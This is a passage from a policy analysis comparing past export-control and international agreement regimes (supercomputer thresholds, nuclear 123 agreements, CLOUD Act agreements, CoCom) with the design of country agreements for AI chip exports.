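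The notices let officials use information that exporters didn't have. In nine cases, officials objected to a buyer who had already received a fast computer without a licence. Four of those buyers were in India, and the objections to them followed new sanctions over India's 1998 nuclear tests, so those four cases don't show that exporters had screened badly.

Inspections were harder to manage. The law required the Commerce Department to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that went to a tier 3 country. In the first year, the department visited 104 of 390, or 27%. Nearly two-thirds of the rest were in China, which had not allowed such visits before June 1998. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by January 2002 the backlog had reached about 700, including computers that were no longer fast enough to be controlled. A year later, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing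 the requirements.

Inspectors could confirm where a computer was, but could not easily confirm how it was being used. They asked whether anyone had remote access and for what purpose. Checking the answers would have required experts to examine the computer's internal data, which GAO considered costly and intrusive.

AI chips are easier to inspect than supercomputers in one respect, because thousands of them sit in the same building. A single visit to a data centre could confirm the location of more chips than the number of supercomputers the US exported in 1997. Working out who uses the chips is at least as hard, since a large data centre may have many customers who never enter the building.

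### How quickly did the thresholds become outdated?

The government had to keep raising the limits because ordinary computers were catching up with them. The table shows the maximum speed of computer that civilian buyers in tier 3 countries could import without a licence at selected dates.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
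| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in just over six years, doubling about every 15 months. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many office machines would have needed a licence under the 1996 limit.

Under the 1997 law, the president had to justify each increase in the limit in a report to Congress, and a higher threshold for notices could take effect only six months later. At the pace in the table, the limit would have needed to rise by another third during that time. Congress later shortened the wait to 60 days.

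Even the higher limits did not account for clusters of connected computers. By 2000, engineers could link readily available machines to reach about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single computer. GAO concluded that year that the controls were ineffective. The government eventually changed the measure as well as the limit, replacing MTOPS with weighted teraflops, as GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) describes.

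BIS has avoided part of this problem by adding up TPP across a data centre, but its thresholds can still become outdated. The limit of 12 million TPP in the November 2026 rule is about 750 H100s but only about 300 of the newer GB300s. As chips improve, it will take fewer of them to reach the limit, so more data centres will need licences unless BIS raises it.

Country agreements can have the same problem. If 20 agreements each set their own performance limit, officials would have to revise all 20. The agreements could instead refer to a limit in the general regulations, but they would then depend on a rule that one side could change alone.

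### Nuclear cooperation agreements

The United States can export reactors and reactor fuel only to countries with which it has a nuclear cooperation agreement. These are called 123 agreements, after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that sets their terms. About two dozen were in force at the end of 2024, and they covered nearly twice as many countries because one applies to the whole European Union.

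The law provides a partial template by listing nine conditions, such as international inspections and US consent before a partner passes on the material. The agreements are still not quick or automatic. US diplomats negotiate them with technical help from the Department of Energy, officials assess the risk that nuclear weapons will spread, and the president submits the result to Congress. Exporters still need licences, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026) explains. An agreement therefore adds to the work of licensing.

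Negotiating times vary widely. An agreement with the Philippines took unusually little time, about a year from November 2022 to November 2023, and came into force the following July. Talks with Saudi Arabia continued through several US administrations, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Saudi Arabia, U.S. sign civil nuclear energy deal*.

The main difficulty with Saudi Arabia was agreeing on terms, not drafting the text. Earlier U.S. administrations wanted the kingdom to accept stricter inspections or give up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, both of which can produce material for weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. The two governments announced in November 2025 that they had completed negotiations, but they did not sign the agreement until July 2026. Congress received the text on 24 August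 for a 90-day review, according to the Arms Control Association (2026).

Even then, President Trump said the U.S.-Saudi nuclear deal depended on Saudi recognition of Israel, which left the deal's future in doubt (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*). A template can settle much of the wording in advance, but it can't stop either side from bringing in another issue. Investment and the war with Iran have complicated the chip agreements with the Gulf states in the same way.

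Nuclear agreements can remain useful longer than chip agreements. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes a decades-long partnership. Two years of talks would equal about 7% of the term of a 30-year agreement, but half the useful life of a server that becomes outdated in four years. A chip agreement could cover several generations of hardware, but only if its terms didn't depend on today's chip models.

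### Agreements on electronic evidence

The CLOUD Act, passed in March 2018, lets the United States make agreements under which police in one country can order a company in the other to hand over electronic evidence. Without an agreement, police generally have to ask the other government to obtain the evidence, which can take many months. The resemblance to chip exports is limited because no goods cross a border, but these agreements do replace individual government reviews with a standing arrangement.

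Only two agreements had taken effect by the end of 2024. Britain signed its agreement in October 2019, and it took effect three years later. Australia's took more than four years, with talks beginning in October 2019, a signing in December 2021 and entry into force in January 2024.

The Australian text closely follows the British one, which may have saved drafting time, but Australia still had to pass its own law before American orders could take effect there. The US attorney general, with the secretary of state's agreement, must certify that a partner's laws protect privacy and civil liberties, and Congress has 180 days to object. The attorney general must renew the finding every five years.

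This is a lot of work for one partner, and the amount doesn't depend on how often the agreement is used. It is most worthwhile when the agreement replaces many separate requests, as a chip agreement does when it lets an approved buyer order repeatedly without licences. A country whose police rarely need American data would gain little from a data-access agreement, even one that is easy to draft.

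### What did CoCom save, and what did it cost?

Western governments set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. It had 17 members by the end of the Cold War. McLoughlin and Fergusson explain that the members met regularly in Paris to agree on common lists of controlled goods, and that each could block another member's exports.

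Because they shared a list, the 17 member governments did not need a separate agreement between each pair, which would have meant 136 agreements. The list also reduced the risk that a company would lose a sale to a competitor in another member country with looser rules.

The number of licences still depended on what was on the list. When CoCom relaxed its requirements at the end of the Cold War, American licence applications fell from around 125,000 a year to around 25,000, mainly because less was controlled, as with the 1996 tiers.

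Members accepted slower changes in exchange for common rules. In September 1993 the United States proposed raising the limit for computers to 500 MTOPS, but its partners would agree only to 260. It also had to compromise in its separate supercomputer agreement with Japan, where it wanted 2,000 MTOPS and got 1,500. Whether a change needs a partner's consent can therefore affect the pace of revision more than whether an arrangement has two members or 17.

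CoCom ended in March 1994, partly because its members could no longer agree on which countries to restrict exports to. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 with 33 members and left licensing decisions to each government. Members report certain sales and refusals to one another, but one may sell what another has refused to sell. They don't have to reach consensus on each export, but they lose much of the benefit of acting together.

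CoCom is a poor guide to how burdensome it is to negotiate with buyers, because its members were mostly suppliers agreeing on what to withhold from others. The United States needs less help from other suppliers to control AI chips because its rules already reach most of the world's production. Allies can still save it work after a sale. According to GAO, Britain, France and Germany would not let US officials inspect supercomputers on their territory in the 1990s, but they did the checks themselves and passed on the results.

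### How the cases compare

| Arrangement | Partners | Time to conclude | Upkeep | Response to technical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Japan supercomputer agreement | 1 | About 3 months for the 1991 revision | Reviews of each other's licences, repeated renegotiation | Moved from named models to a threshold, which soon became outdated |
| US–India supercomputer sales | 1 | A 2-year dispute over one computer, without a sale | US security at the site until 1994 | New terms for each computer |
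| Supercomputer tiers, 1996 | 191 countries, as recipients | About 11 months from review to rule | Company screening, later notices and inspections | Frequent increases, then a new measure |
| Nuclear cooperation agreements | About two dozen agreements | From about a year to many years | Licences and inspections | Little pressure, since reactors change slowly |
| CLOUD Act agreements | 2 by the end of 2024 | More than 4 years to take effect | New certification every 5 years | Terms don't depend on computer speed |
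| CoCom | 17 members | Founded in 1949 and revised until 1994 | Regular meetings and consensus | Slow when members disagreed |

The times are not strictly comparable. The tiers took 11 months because the United States could impose them on buyers without their consent, although it still had to consult Japan under the 1984 agreement. The other arrangements needed a partner's consent from the start. The figures also don't measure staff time, so they can't show whether the earlier example's break-even point of about eight countries is right.

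Earlier agreements give reason to doubt the example's assumption that an agreement halves the number of licence applications. India's guidelines and the nuclear agreements left each export subject to review. An agreement is more likely to save work if it removes case-by-case review, as the CLOUD Act agreements do for requests between governments and the July 2026 rule does for approved buyers in the Emirates.

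The cases also suggest that a template would save less time than the 70% assumed in the example, because it doesn't shorten the time taken by domestic laws, reviews by Congress and disputes over terms. These still took years, even though the nuclear agreements have had standard conditions for decades and the Australian negotiators had a finished British text.

Supercomputer controls are the clearest example of how general rules can become burdensome. The 1996 tiers needed several revisions within six years, and Congress added notices and inspections that officials could not drop once the computers became ordinary. AI chips are also improving quickly, so a general rule for them will probably need frequent rewriting, which would reduce the advantage that a general rule had over agreements in the earlier example.
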